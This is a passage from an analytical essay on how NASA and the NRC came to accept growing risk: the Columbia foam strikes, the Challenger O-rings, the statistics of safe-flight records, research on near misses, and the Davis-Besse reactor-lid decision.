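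Some evidence suggested that debris posed little danger to the shuttle's tiles. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated in 1990 that tile failure would destroy an orbiter about once in 1,000 flights, and attributed about 40 percent of that risk to debris, or one loss in 2,500 flights. The foam that destroyed Columbia, however, hit the leading edge of a wing. A leading-edge panel had come back gouged from STS-45 in March 1992. NASA closed that case as unexplained but "most likely orbital debris", although its safety office was still worried two days before the next launch. Laboratory tests later found man-made material in the panel but did not establish where it came from.

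### An anomaly that became an "action"

Atlantis launched on mission STS-112 on October 7, 2002. Thirty-three seconds later, a piece of the left bipod ramp broke away and hit one of the boosters, tearing a hole in its insulation about four inches wide and three inches deep.

The engineers who reviewed launch photographs recommended declaring an In-Flight Anomaly, as NASA had done for every earlier bipod loss it knew about. The Program Requirements Control Board, a panel of managers under shuttle program manager Ron Dittemore, rejected the recommendation. Dittemore instead assigned the tank project an "action", a task with a due date, to find the cause and propose a remedy.

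An action did not have to be complete before the next launch. The panel set a deadline of December 5 for explaining the foam loss, although the next mission, STS-113, was due to launch on November 10. The deadline later slipped until after the planned return of STS-107, Columbia's last flight. The program had therefore decided to fly twice before learning why the foam had come off. The Board attributes this decision mainly to years of treating foam as harmless, and partly to a tight schedule for building the space station.

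At the STS-113 readiness review on October 31, Jerry Smelser, the tank project manager, presented the case for flying. He argued in his slides that foam had never caused "safety of flight" damage in 112 flights, that experienced workers had applied it, and that the ramp's design and production had not changed for many flights. He concluded that the tank was safe to fly with "no added risk".

The claim about the design was false, because the ramp had changed. The workers' experience was not reassuring either, since equally experienced people had made the ramp that failed. Smelser also argued that another loss of foam was no more likely than on previous flights, which was probably true but meant that the next ramp was as likely to shed foam as the earlier ones. Without any new engineering analysis, the argument relied on the shuttle having returned safely each time.

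### The 99 percent estimate

NASA's headquarters safety office also told the reviewers there was a 99 percent probability that foam would not come off the same area again, although nobody had changed the foam since STS-112. The office based this on the rate of loss over 61 flights. It probably counted one loss in 122 ramps, two on each flight, which is a rate of 0.8 percent.

The Board called the calculation "sleight-of-hand" and gave several reasons for rejecting it:

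- It treated the two ramps as equally likely to shed, although only the left one ever had.
- The 61 flights started after STS-50, which left out that loss and the two before it.
- Flights without usable pictures counted as flights without a loss.

NASA could have made a better estimate from the data it already had. It had recorded four foam losses from the left ramp, and investigators later counted about 71 flights up to then with usable images, which gives a rate of 5.6 percent. Including Columbia's loss and two that NASA had overlooked raises the rate to about 10 percent. At that rate, the chance of at least one more loss on the next two flights was 19 percent, compared with the roughly 2 percent implied by the safety office's estimate.

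Bryan O'Connor, NASA's most senior safety official, questioned the tank project's reasoning at the review. The participants agreed to call foam loss an accepted risk instead of "not a safety-of-flight issue", then signed the certificate for launch. Nobody updated Hazard Report 37 because NASA had no procedure that required a new hazard analysis after an anomaly. STS-113 launched at night, and no camera recorded whether its tank lost foam.

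Program rules required reviewers to discuss open In-Flight Anomalies at readiness reviews, but the foam loss on STS-112 had been classified only as an action. The documents from the STS-107 review do not mention it.

### A near miss in 1988

Atlantis had already suffered a much worse strike on STS-27R in December 1988, a few months after NASA resumed flights following Challenger. About 85 seconds after launch, debris, most likely insulation from the nose of the right booster, struck the orbiter's underside. The next day Mission Control asked the crew to inspect the damage with a camera on the robot arm. The commander, Robert Gibson, thought the orbiter looked as if someone had fired a shotgun at it.

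This was a secret military mission, so the crew had to encrypt their video and send it at low resolution. According to Discover, controllers watched it and told the crew there was no cause for concern. The astronaut Seddon writes in *Almost a Disaster* that the pictures were too grainy to show the damage.

After the landing, engineers counted 707 dents, 298 of them more than an inch across. One tile was missing, and re-entry had damaged the metal behind it. That tile happened to sit over a thick aluminium plate covering an antenna. Gibson later told the Board that without the plate the heat might have burned through.

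NASA closed the case because future boosters would carry an improved insulating material. The team that investigated the damage had gone further, recommending that the program look for ways to eliminate debris sources or limit the harm they could do. It also noted that attention to tile damage rose and fell with its severity. Officials had fixed the material they blamed, but debris from the tank remained a separate problem.

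The Board contrasts the prompt inspection in 1988 with the refusal to inspect Columbia. The contrast is fair for the decision to inspect, but the 1988 inspection falsely reassured controllers, and the crew survived by luck.

### The strike on Columbia

About 82 seconds after Columbia launched on January 16, 2003, foam from the left bipod ramp hit the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) identifies the resulting breach in the leading edge near panel 8 as the physical cause of the accident. On February 1, superheated air entered the wing during re-entry and melted its aluminium structure. The orbiter broke up 16 minutes before it was due to land.

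The photo engineers noticed the strike the day after launch. It was the largest they had ever seen, and none of their cameras had a clear view of where the foam had hit. Their chair, Bob Page, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy, to get pictures of the wing in orbit. The US military could take them from the ground or from space.

United Space Alliance, the contractor that ran most shuttle operations, classed the strike as "out of family", so the rules required its engineers and NASA's to analyse it together. They should have formed a "Tiger Team" with set procedures and a manager in charge. Instead they worked as a Debris Assessment Team, and the mission's managers gave them little beyond a deadline. Before any analysis began, senior managers said the work could wait until after the holiday weekend, but Boeing's engineers worked through the weekend anyway.

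Engineers assessing the Columbia strike used a formula called Crater, which predicts how deeply debris will penetrate a tile. Earlier tests had checked it on pieces of up to 3 cubic inches, but the piece that hit Columbia measured about 1,200. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile was thick. The engineers discounted this because Crater had overestimated damage in the small-scale tests and did not account for the tile's denser bottom layer. For the wing's leading edge, they used a similar formula based on tests with ice, which predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees. In one of their scenarios the foam hit the edge at 21 degrees, but they judged that the panel would hold because foam is less dense than ice.

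The danger depended on where the foam had hit, and only pictures could show that. On January 21 Bob White, a manager at United Space Alliance, asked Lambert Austin at Johnson Space Center how to get them. The same day Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the Debris Assessment Team, e-mailed his engineering managers to ask whether they could "petition (beg)" for outside help.

Hale and Austin both approached the Defense Department about getting pictures. On the morning of January 22, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team, asked other managers whether anyone had a "requirement" for them. The managers knew of none, and she did not ask the team analysing the strike. NASA withdrew the request within 90 minutes of making it.

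The engineers then heard they would need to show a "mandatory need", a term nobody defined for them. They wanted the pictures to find out how bad the damage was, but had to prove it was bad before they could get them. As on the eve of the Challenger launch, the burden of proof had moved to the people who feared danger. Rocha wrote an e-mail describing the refusal as "bordering on irresponsible" but did not send it, because he did not want to go over his managers' heads.

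Meanwhile the strike was losing its out-of-family status, though no analysis justified the change. On January 20 the debris was compared in the mission log with the piece from STS-112, which had measured 240 cubic inches, a fifth of the later estimate for Columbia's, and had hit a booster instead of a wing. By January 22 a safety manager at Johnson had heard that the event was in family, and he told this to a colleague from headquarters who asked about pictures. The colleague also spoke to O'Connor, who left the matter to the shuttle's managers.

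Shuttle managers knew that foam could be dangerous in principle. Ham asked by e-mail whether foam's low density ruled out serious damage from any piece. Austin replied "NO" and listed the leading-edge panels among the critical areas. Calvin Schomburg, an engineer whom managers trusted on tiles, wrote that a large enough piece in the wrong place could destroy the orbiter, but he expected only a gouge like those on earlier flights.

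On January 24 the team reported that its analysis showed no safety-of-flight issue, and stressed how uncertain this result was. An hour later another manager, Don McCormack, summarized the results for the Mission Management Team. He mentioned the uncertainty but did not show the charts. Ham asked whether the damage would be only a turnaround issue, and McCormack agreed. The official minutes left out this discussion.

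On January 27 several engineers, including Rocha, told a manager that they agreed with the conclusion, although most of them still wanted pictures. The engineers never found that Columbia was unsafe, but the managers refused the pictures that could have changed that finding. Two days later a senior official at headquarters accepted a military offer to take pictures, but only at low priority because the Mission Management Team had found no safety-of-flight issue, and no pictures were taken.

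Ham had also said that nothing could be done about damage in orbit. At the Board's request, NASA later examined this assumption and found that workers could have had Atlantis ready to launch by February 10 without skipping any necessary tests, while Columbia's crew could have made their air last until February 15. A rescue would have exposed a second crew to the same foam hazard and left almost no room for delay. It would also have required NASA to know about the hole within the first week of the flight, so the lack of pictures was decisive.

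### Where the foam case differed from the O-rings

Accepting foam damage was a smaller step than accepting burned O-rings, since replacing tiles was already routine. This may help explain why investigators found no series of increasingly worried memos like the one before the Challenger accident. A few people objected over the years, including the STS-27R investigators and the photo engineers after STS-112, but each group was responding to a particular event. Even after the accident, Dittemore said that managers had been comfortable with their assessments of foam. Vaughan's account of a sincerely shared belief fits the years of foam decisions better than it fits the night before the Challenger launch.

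The people on the Challenger call had only a few hours, but they could have kept the crew safe by postponing the launch. In 2003 Columbia's crew was already in orbit. Engineers at several centres had two weeks to exchange ideas, but they had no structure for getting their doubts to the people in charge.

Reviewers compared the latest foam damage with damage from earlier flights, even though the original standard was still readily available. Anyone who had checked the damage against that standard in 2003 would have found a breach on every flight.

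## What uneventful outcomes do and do not show

Before both shuttle accidents, managers took earlier safe returns as a reason to fly again. Jerry Smelser, for example, cited 112 of them in defence of the fuel tank. A safe return is some evidence of safety, and we can use probability theory to calculate how much.

### What 24 safe flights can rule out

Suppose that every flight has the same chance, p, of destroying the shuttle, and that the result of one flight does not affect the next. The chance of surviving one flight is 1 − p, so the chance of surviving n flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a long run of safe flights becomes. Statisticians commonly draw the line at the value of p that would produce such a run only 5 percent of the time:

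(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This value is the 95 percent upper limit on the risk. When n is large, it is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications in more than 30 patients.

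The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before Challenger's last launch, which gives a 95 percent upper limit of nearly 12 percent on the chance of a loss per flight. Smelser's 112 flights give a limit of 2.6 percent, or about 1 in 38, for dangerous foam damage. NASA would have needed 298 safe flights to lower the limit to 1 in 100, and about 300,000, or one a day for more than 800 years, to lower it to its managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000.

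A limit of 12 percent does not mean that the risk was 12 percent. Much lower risks fit the same record:

| True risk of loss on each flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 12 | 12% |
| 1 in 10 | 8% |

Twenty-four safe flights were likely under both the managers' estimate and the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100, and only 1.27 times as likely under the managers'. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally likely to be right should therefore have ended up 56 percent confident in the managers'. The flights were much better evidence against extreme danger, since they were about ten times as likely at a risk of 1 in 100 as at 1 in 10. A short run of successes can help distinguish a very dangerous machine from a fairly dangerous one, but it provides almost no evidence about whether a machine is fairly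 dangerous or extremely safe.

### Starting from other rockets

Feynman pointed out that at a risk of 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He preferred to base his estimate on the history of rockets. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had studied nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets and found 121 failures, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that careful selection and inspection might bring the failure rate below 1 in 100. The shuttle had two such rockets, so its risk from them was twice that of a single rocket.

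NASA officials replied that Ullian's rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether they meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it should be. Estimates for the shuttle's main engines varied just as widely. The manufacturer's engineers put the risk of failure at 1 in 10,000, Marshall's engineers at 1 in 300, and NASA's managers at 1 in 100,000. An independent consultant thought 1 or 2 in 100 was reasonable.

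Bayesian statistics offers a way to combine an earlier belief, called a prior, with a flight record. The simplest prior is uniform, which means treating every value of p from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After 24 safe flights, each value gets a weight proportional to (1 − p)^24, and the new estimate is the weighted average of p. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, it is:

∫ p(1 − p)^24 dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)^24 dp = (1/650) ÷ (1/25) = 1/26

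The estimated risk on the next flight is therefore 3.8 percent. The general formula is 1/(n + 2), where n is the number of flights without a failure, which gives a risk of 50 percent before the first flight. No engineer believed that, so much of the apparent improvement comes from correcting an absurd starting point. The Jeffreys prior, another standard prior intended to be neutral, gives 2 percent from the same flights. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns of such conflicts and recommends building all the available information into the prior.

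Ullian's data provide one such prior. Doubling Feynman's 1 in 50 for mature rockets gives 1 in 25 for a shuttle. If an analyst treats that figure as equivalent to one loss in 25 earlier flights, 24 safe flights reduce the estimate to 1 in 49. For a manager who starts from one loss in 100,000 flights, the same 24 flights reduce it only to 1 in 100,024, so nearly all of the manager's confidence must have come from something other than those flights.

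A cautious reviewer who uses the 95 percent upper limit as the estimate can go wrong in later calculations. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when people combine several such figures. Suppose a vehicle has flown 24 times without a failure in any of its ten critical parts. The upper limit for each part's failure rate is about 12 percent. If each part really failed that often, about 70 percent of flights would end in disaster, although all 24 succeeded.

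### NASA's later estimates

After 30 years of shuttle flights, the NASA analyst Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the program's latest risk model to estimate how dangerous earlier flights had been. The method, probabilistic risk assessment, adds up the chances of many possible accident sequences. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives the resulting risk for the first flight, in 1981, as 1 in 12. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report with slightly higher figures, 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. These estimates make even the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 look far too optimistic.

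On these estimates, NASA had been lucky to fly 24 times without a loss. Hamlin included both accidents in the calculation, and hindsight may have inflated the estimates for their causes. But the estimates are consistent with the actual record. At a risk of 1 in 10 per flight, the chance of at most one loss in the first 25 flights would be about 27 percent.

Benjamin and colleagues estimate that the true risk before Challenger's last flight, in January 1986, was about five times what a detailed assessment would have shown at the time. The difference came mainly from the dangers that later destroyed Challenger and Columbia, which an analyst then would have missed or underestimated.

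Flying also did little to make the shuttle safer. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and then changed in steps. It fell by about 40 percent with the redesign after Challenger. It rose by about 80 percent in the late 1990s, when NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam and more debris began hitting the orbiter. After Columbia, it fell by about 35 percent.

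Benjamin and colleagues fit a smoother curve to several launch vehicles, including the shuttle, with the chance of loss halving after about 40 flights. They attribute the decline to a policy of removing each hidden danger as soon as it appears. That description matches the shuttle's main engines fairly well. Feynman counted about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running, 13 of them in the first half, and engineers had worked to fix each problem. The O-ring danger appeared in 1981 but stayed in the design until after the accident, so Hamlin's steps describe that case better.

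### Flights that were not alike

The rule of three requires independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Statistics for Business* notes. The change of foam in the 1990s violated the requirement of constant probability, since flights with the old foam could not show how the new foam would behave. So did the cold on the morning of the Challenger launch. The coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F, and the statisticians who later studied the decision put the expected temperature at 31°F, slightly above the 26°F forecast. The 24 safe flights could support a launch at 31°F only if the joint worked the same way when more than 20 degrees colder, and Thiokol's engineers doubted that it did. A new AI model is also a changed system, and its predecessor's clean record is evidence of its safety only to the extent that the two behave alike.

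No earlier flight had been that cold, but the earlier flights did contain a warning. The statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley published *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* in 1989, and Cherry's *Challenger* reprints their introduction with two plots of damage to field-joint O-rings against temperature. The first plot, which they say played an important role on the eve of the launch, shows only the seven flights with damage. The coldest of these had the most damaged rings, but one of the warmest had two, so the points formed a rough U. People concluded that past flights gave no evidence of a temperature effect.

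The second plot also includes the flights without damage. Analysts had left these out because they thought undamaged flights had nothing to show about temperature. In fact all 16 of them had launched at above 65°F. (The total is 23 because one flight's boosters sank before anyone could inspect them.)

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with damage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 65°F | 4 | 4 |
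| Above 65°F | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 250. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because a dividing line is easy to pick after seeing the data. Still, the pattern was much clearer than in the first plot, and it came from the uneventful flights. Although those flights were poor evidence that the joint was safe in general, they were good evidence about the conditions in which it stayed undamaged.

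Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley used logistic regression, which fits a curve to the probability of an event as conditions change. They estimated at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic field-joint failure at 31°F. Waiting until the joints reached 60°F would have lowered that minimum to 2 percent. The 13 percent is uncertain because they had to extend the curve 22 degrees below the coldest earlier flight, and because they knew from the accident which variable to examine. It is more certain that cold increased the risk, because laboratory tests had already shown that cold rubber recovered its shape slowly.

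If the chance of losing the shuttle was about 13 percent, roughly seven in eight flights launched in that cold would have returned safely. NASA could easily have launched Challenger that morning, recovered it, and added 31°F to the list of temperatures at which the shuttle had flown safely.

### Damage that counted as success

A zero-failure record also depends on what people count as a failure. Feynman's best example is the certification of turbine blades in the main engines' fuel pumps. Under the original rule, borrowed from civil aviation, engineers could certify a running time only if two sample engines ran twice that long without failure. Aviation regulators counted a cracked blade as a failure. When blades began to crack, engineers gave up the factor of two and set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the time at which they had found the earliest cracks.

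Supporters of the engine later changed their argument again, saying that only a completely broken blade counted as a failure. By that definition, no engine had ever failed. Cracks became a maintenance problem, much as foam strikes became a matter of repairs between flights. Feynman acknowledged that this might be justified. Three engines had run for about 3,000 seconds with a few cracked blades and none had broken, but nobody had shown that cracks always grew slowly enough.

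Feynman objected to officials' claim that the O-rings had a "safety factor of three." On flight 51-C, gas had burned through a third of a ring's radius, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when cut to a depth of one full radius. Feynman compared this with a bridge. An engineer may design a bridge to carry three times its expected load, as a precaution against heavier traffic or weak materials. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge does not have a safety factor of three, and its design has failed even though it is still standing.

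Thiokol's formula for predicting erosion did not justify the officials' confidence either. Feynman noted that some of the data points used to fit it were twice as high as the curve, so erosion of twice the predicted depth should not have surprised anyone.

Feynman saw no such decline in standards among the people who tested the shuttle's flight software. They worked independently of its developers. They had found only about six errors, and they treated each one as very serious even though none had harmed anyone.

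A flight that returns with a burned ring provides two pieces of information, the safe return and the burn. Suppose an engineer is 90 percent sure that a joint is sound. If it is, about 1 flight in 50 will come back with damage and practically none will be lost. If it is faulty, 1 in 3 will come back with damage and 1 in 50 will be lost. These are invented numbers, but they show how to weigh such a flight:

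- **Counting only the safe return:** the engineer's confidence rises slightly, from 90 to 90.2 percent.
- **Counting the damage as well:** a damaged return is almost 17 times as likely from a faulty joint, so the engineer's confidence falls to 35 percent.

An engineer who records the flight simply as a success moves slightly in the wrong direction and misses a reason for serious doubt.

### How people judge near misses

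Experiments suggest that many people treat lucky escapes as successes. In Dillon and Tinsley's *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (2008), students and NASA employees and contractors rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a failure or a near miss. They rated the manager with the near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated the one who failed differently from both.

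Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change what people choose. In one experiment, both groups saw data about failures, but only one group read a final paragraph about near misses. Across these experiments, people with near-miss information felt less at risk and tended to choose the riskier option.

Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people came to feel safer after a near miss without necessarily changing their estimate of the probability of failure. Participants should have lowered that estimate if they were treating the near miss as evidence of safety, which might seem reasonable since disaster did not happen. Dillon and Tinsley suspect that the feeling of safety comes from associating the event with a good outcome, whereas people work out a probability by following rules.

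Expertise may not protect people from this effect. *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin, 2011) reports later experiments on floods and storms. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss.

Whether people become bolder after a near miss depends on how they interpret it, which Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) studied in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes two interpretations. In a "resilient" near miss, people see a disaster that they avoided, and they prepare less for the next one than people who do not see it that way. In a "vulnerable" near miss, people see a disaster that almost happened, usually because something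 reminds them of the harm it could have done, and they take more precautions than people who found the escape reassuring. This shows that a reminder of possible harm can counteract false reassurance, but not that a near miss makes people more careful than they would have been without one.

Managers could interpret the burned nozzle joint on flight 51-B as evidence that the backup ring had worked, or as evidence that one of the two barriers against disaster had failed completely and the other had started to burn. People may differ in which interpretation they tend to favor. *A Polytomous Item Response Theory Model for Measuring Near-Miss Appraisal* describes a questionnaire, developed with 298 online respondents, that measures this tendency. If the questionnaire also predicts professional decisions, the choice of reviewers could affect how an organization responds to a near miss.

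Much of the experimental evidence comes from Dillon, Tinsley and their collaborators, so replications by independent teams would be valuable. Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Dillon cites work by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter on two hurricanes in 1996. Many people in South Carolina evacuated before Hurricane Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Hurricane Fran approached later that year, the false alarm played only a minor role in their decisions about whether to evacuate.

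In a survey of agricultural students in Ireland, *Do social influences, awareness, or experience matter?*, 106 students reported a close call on a farm in the past year. Between 78 and 91 percent of them rated the risk as high, depending on the hazard, and the link between close calls and higher perceived risk was statistically significant. Students on more dangerous farms would have both more close calls and better reasons to worry, which could explain why this result appears to contradict the experiments. The survey also measured only perceived risk, which does not show whether students worked more carefully after a close call.

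## Why reviewers and regulators let limits move

NASA had several groups whose job was to catch engineers or managers who mistook a lucky escape for a success. Reviewers, safety staff and an outside advisory panel all let the shuttle keep flying despite burned O-rings and shedding foam. External regulators have made similar mistakes, and some changed their own criteria in the process.

### What NASA's reviewers had to go on

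People throughout NASA knew that O-rings burned and foam fell off, so what Vaughan calls structural secrecy affected only their view of how dangerous these problems were. Higher-level reviewers could challenge a project engineer's calculation but had no separate analysis of their own.

At the July 1985 review after flight 51-B, managers told Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at NASA headquarters, that the higher-pressure leak check would minimize or eliminate erosion in the nozzle joints. According to *The Silent Safety Program*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, technicians had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints, and all four had eroded. The Commission concluded that Moore had been unintentionally misled.

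The program office at Johnson, one level below Moore, had stopped receiving routine reports of many hardware problems, including those with the O-rings, without anyone needing to conceal them. Until 1983, the project offices had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware to Johnson. NASA then limited the requirement to shared hardware and the points where one project's parts met another's. Johnson's safety director proposed the change and later said he had wanted to streamline the system. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent its monthly list of open problems to many people, but only one of them, a flight control engineer, was at Johnson.

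### A safety staff that depended on the program

NASA's chief engineer was responsible for safety across the agency and had a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth. At Marshall, the head of reliability and quality reported to the director who oversaw development of the hardware. At Kennedy, most safety units reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttle for launch.

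Vaughan adds that the safety staff got its money and authority from the organization it checked, shrank as flights became more frequent, and could not run its own tests. Nobody thought to invite a safety engineer to the teleconference the evening before the Challenger launch. The Commission noticed that no witness had mentioned the safety staff in many hours of testimony.

The Commission thought an effective safety staff might have prevented the accident. Wiley Bunn, who directed reliability and quality at Marshall, conceded that his office had the data on rising O-ring damage and that nobody had assembled it. But engineers at Thiokol and Marshall already knew about the damage and had explanations for it. A safety engineer who plotted the trend would have heard those explanations and struggled to refute them without independent tests.

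Congress created the outside panel, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. It was independent, but Vaughan notes that it inspected NASA only infrequently. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) gives an example of the limits of periodic visits. In November 1996 the advisory panel found no unacceptable risks from efforts to streamline the shuttle program, which included a move to a single main contractor. Three years later, after several close calls, another team found that the program was using past success to justify accepting more risk. The advisory panel may have been right about what it could see in 1996, since the effects of the change took years to appear.

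### Production pressure and the burden of proof

NASA stopped flights when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. But meeting the schedule helped the agency secure its annual funding from Congress. Vaughan argues that managers therefore would not spend the time and money to thoroughly analyze an ambiguous problem that the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Production pressure did the most harm when evidence was unclear, and it prevented the analysis that might have clarified that evidence.

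When there isn't enough evidence to settle whether a machine is safe, whichever side has the burden of proof loses. Before Challenger's last launch and during Columbia's last flight, managers required the people who feared danger to prove it. A regulator should be better protected against this reversal of the burden if the law lets it act on doubt alone.

### The shutdown order for Davis-Besse

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects commercial reactors, can act against a plant whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that the plant can operate safely. In November 2001 its staff drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse, a reactor in Ohio run by FirstEnergy, but never issued it.

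The order concerned the lid of the reactor vessel, a steel cap six inches thick. Vertical tubes called nozzles pass through it and guide the control rods. Early in 2001, workers at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around some nozzles. If such a crack went all the way around, the pressure could eject the nozzle and let the reactor's cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the operators of the 12 most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by December 31, or explain why they could safely wait. By mid-November ten had inspected or agreed to, and one had received a 19-day extension. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until March 30, 2002, when it would shut down Davis-Besse for refuelling.

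The NRC's Inspector General, its internal watchdog, reconstructed the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2002). On November 16 the NRC's director of reactor regulation sent the draft order to his superior, with a memo calling it "unacceptable" to run the plant past December 31 without an inspection. Around November 27 a senior manager told FirstEnergy's president that the order had gone to the commissioners and asked what the company could do to avoid it. FirstEnergy offered to shut down on February 16, run the reactor 7°F cooler until then, and assign an operator to respond to an accident.

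Between 12 and 16 NRC staff met on November 28 to discuss the offer. They first voted on whether to accept it or issue the order, and three people wanted the order. The manager running the meeting then asked them to vote on whether a nozzle ejection or other serious event was likely before February 16. Everyone agreed that it was unlikely. The next day the director asked the three dissenters whether they wanted to file a formal objection. They did not, and he dropped the order.

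The two votes were on different questions. A person can think an accident unlikely over the next 11 weeks and still lack reasonable assurance that the reactor is sound. Steven Long, a risk analyst who was one of the three, made this point in a memo to the commissioners, *Clarification of the Extent of My Dissent with the Agency's Decision* (Long, 2003). He denied that his second answer meant he saw no significant safety concern. He also recalled that managers had outnumbered technical reviewers at the meeting, and that in the first vote the managers had opposed the order and the reviewers had supported it.

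After the reactor shut down in February, workers found cracks in five nozzles. Beside one of them, boric acid from leaking cooling water had eaten through the steel, leaving a hole about five inches long. Only a stainless steel lining, roughly a third of an inch thick, still held in the cooling water. According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking.

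The hole was there before the delay. It had probably been growing for several years, and an inspection in December would have found much the same damage. Neither the draft order nor FirstEnergy's offer concerned corrosion of the lid, which NRC staff had not anticipated.

### Proof that only an inspection could supply

NRC staff had strong reasons to expect leaks at Davis-Besse. The plant's manufacturer had built six other operating reactors, and all six had cracks in their nozzles or the surrounding welds. FirstEnergy itself estimated that one to nine nozzles were leaking. The plant's licence allowed no leakage of this kind and required a shutdown within 30 hours if anyone found it.

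Many NRC staff nevertheless told the Inspector General that they were unwilling to act without absolute proof of a violation. The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had informally set itself an unreasonably high standard of proof. GAO called this a "Catch-22" because the NRC wanted irrefutable proof before it would order a shutdown, but could get that proof only by shutting the plant down. Columbia's engineers faced the same problem over photographs of the wing.

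Fear of losing in court was part of the reason. A senior official said that the agency tried to ensure it would win and was reluctant to act in grey areas. The worry seems to have been unnecessary, since the NRC's lawyers had no objection to the order. FirstEnergy's president also said he had told the director that the plant would shut down voluntarily if the staff remained unconvinced, and the director confirmed the offer.

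The deadline was also hard to defend. The staff had chosen December 31 mainly because few people and little equipment were available for the inspections. When the commissioners' assistants asked why January 5 would be more dangerous than December 31, the staff had no good answer. They had a strong case for inspecting promptly but spent their effort defending a particular date.

The Inspector General found that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. GAO found no evidence in the NRC's records to confirm or refute this. Nobody had recorded who attended the decisive meeting or how they voted, and the NRC did not give FirstEnergy its written reasons until a year later.

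The NRC's chairman, Richard Meserve, replied on behalf of all five commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (2003). He accepted that the staff should have documented the decision earlier, but called the other findings "unjustified, unfair, and misleading". He pointed out the NRC had always allowed operators to justify a later date, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He said cost mattered only once the staff were satisfied about safety. He also denied that the order required absolute proof, and suggested that the Inspector General had confused the order with a citation for a known leak.

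Meserve was right about the August request and the cracks. When he discussed proof, he was describing what the rules required, whereas the Inspector General was reporting the standard that staff said they had applied. GAO did not necessarily question the decision, given what the NRC knew at the time, but it found that the agency had demanded an unrealistic standard of evidence.

### Seven weeks at a time

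The NRC had no guidance specifically for deciding whether to shut down a plant in this situation. Its staff instead used the guidance for companies' requests to change their licences. Under that guidance, the NRC generally refuses a change that raises the yearly chance of core damage by 1 in 100,000 or more.

GAO reconstructed the estimate for Davis-Besse from two figures. The NRC put the chance that a cracked nozzle would cause a loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year, and the chance that such a loss would damage the core at 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives about 1 in 18,500 per year, more than five times the threshold.

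The NRC (2004) replied that this figure was only an intermediate step. The plant would run for about seven more weeks, so the staff had scaled the figure to that fraction of a year and got about 1 in 200,000. (Multiplying the published figures gives closer to 1 in 140,000.) Both results are below the threshold for refusal, but GAO noted that the NRC's guidance on relaxing a licence's technical conditions suggested a limit of 1 in 2 million, and the NRC's figure was ten times that. In a briefing on November 30, 2001, quoted by the advocacy group NIRS, NRC staff acknowledged that the risk could be "above the normally accepted guidelines", but judged that it would not be undue.

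Counting a short exposure as less risky than a long one is reasonable, but the danger already existed before January 1. Long argued that the same calculation could not have justified waiting even until December 31. About 150 days passed between the request for inspections and that deadline, and at the NRC's annual rate, the risk from those days alone was more than twice what the threshold allowed.

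An agency that restarts the calculation with every extension is using a moving reference. At the same annual rate, it could grant seven consecutive 47-day extensions, and each would pass even though together they would carry almost five times the permitted risk.

Long's other objection was that the NRC had replaced a stricter rule without telling anyone. NRC regulations required an "extremely low probability" that the barrier holding in the cooling water would rupture. By Long's calculation, the criterion the staff used would tolerate two nozzle ejections a year among the country's 69 reactors of this general type. The regulation stayed the same, much as NASA's rule against shedding debris had.

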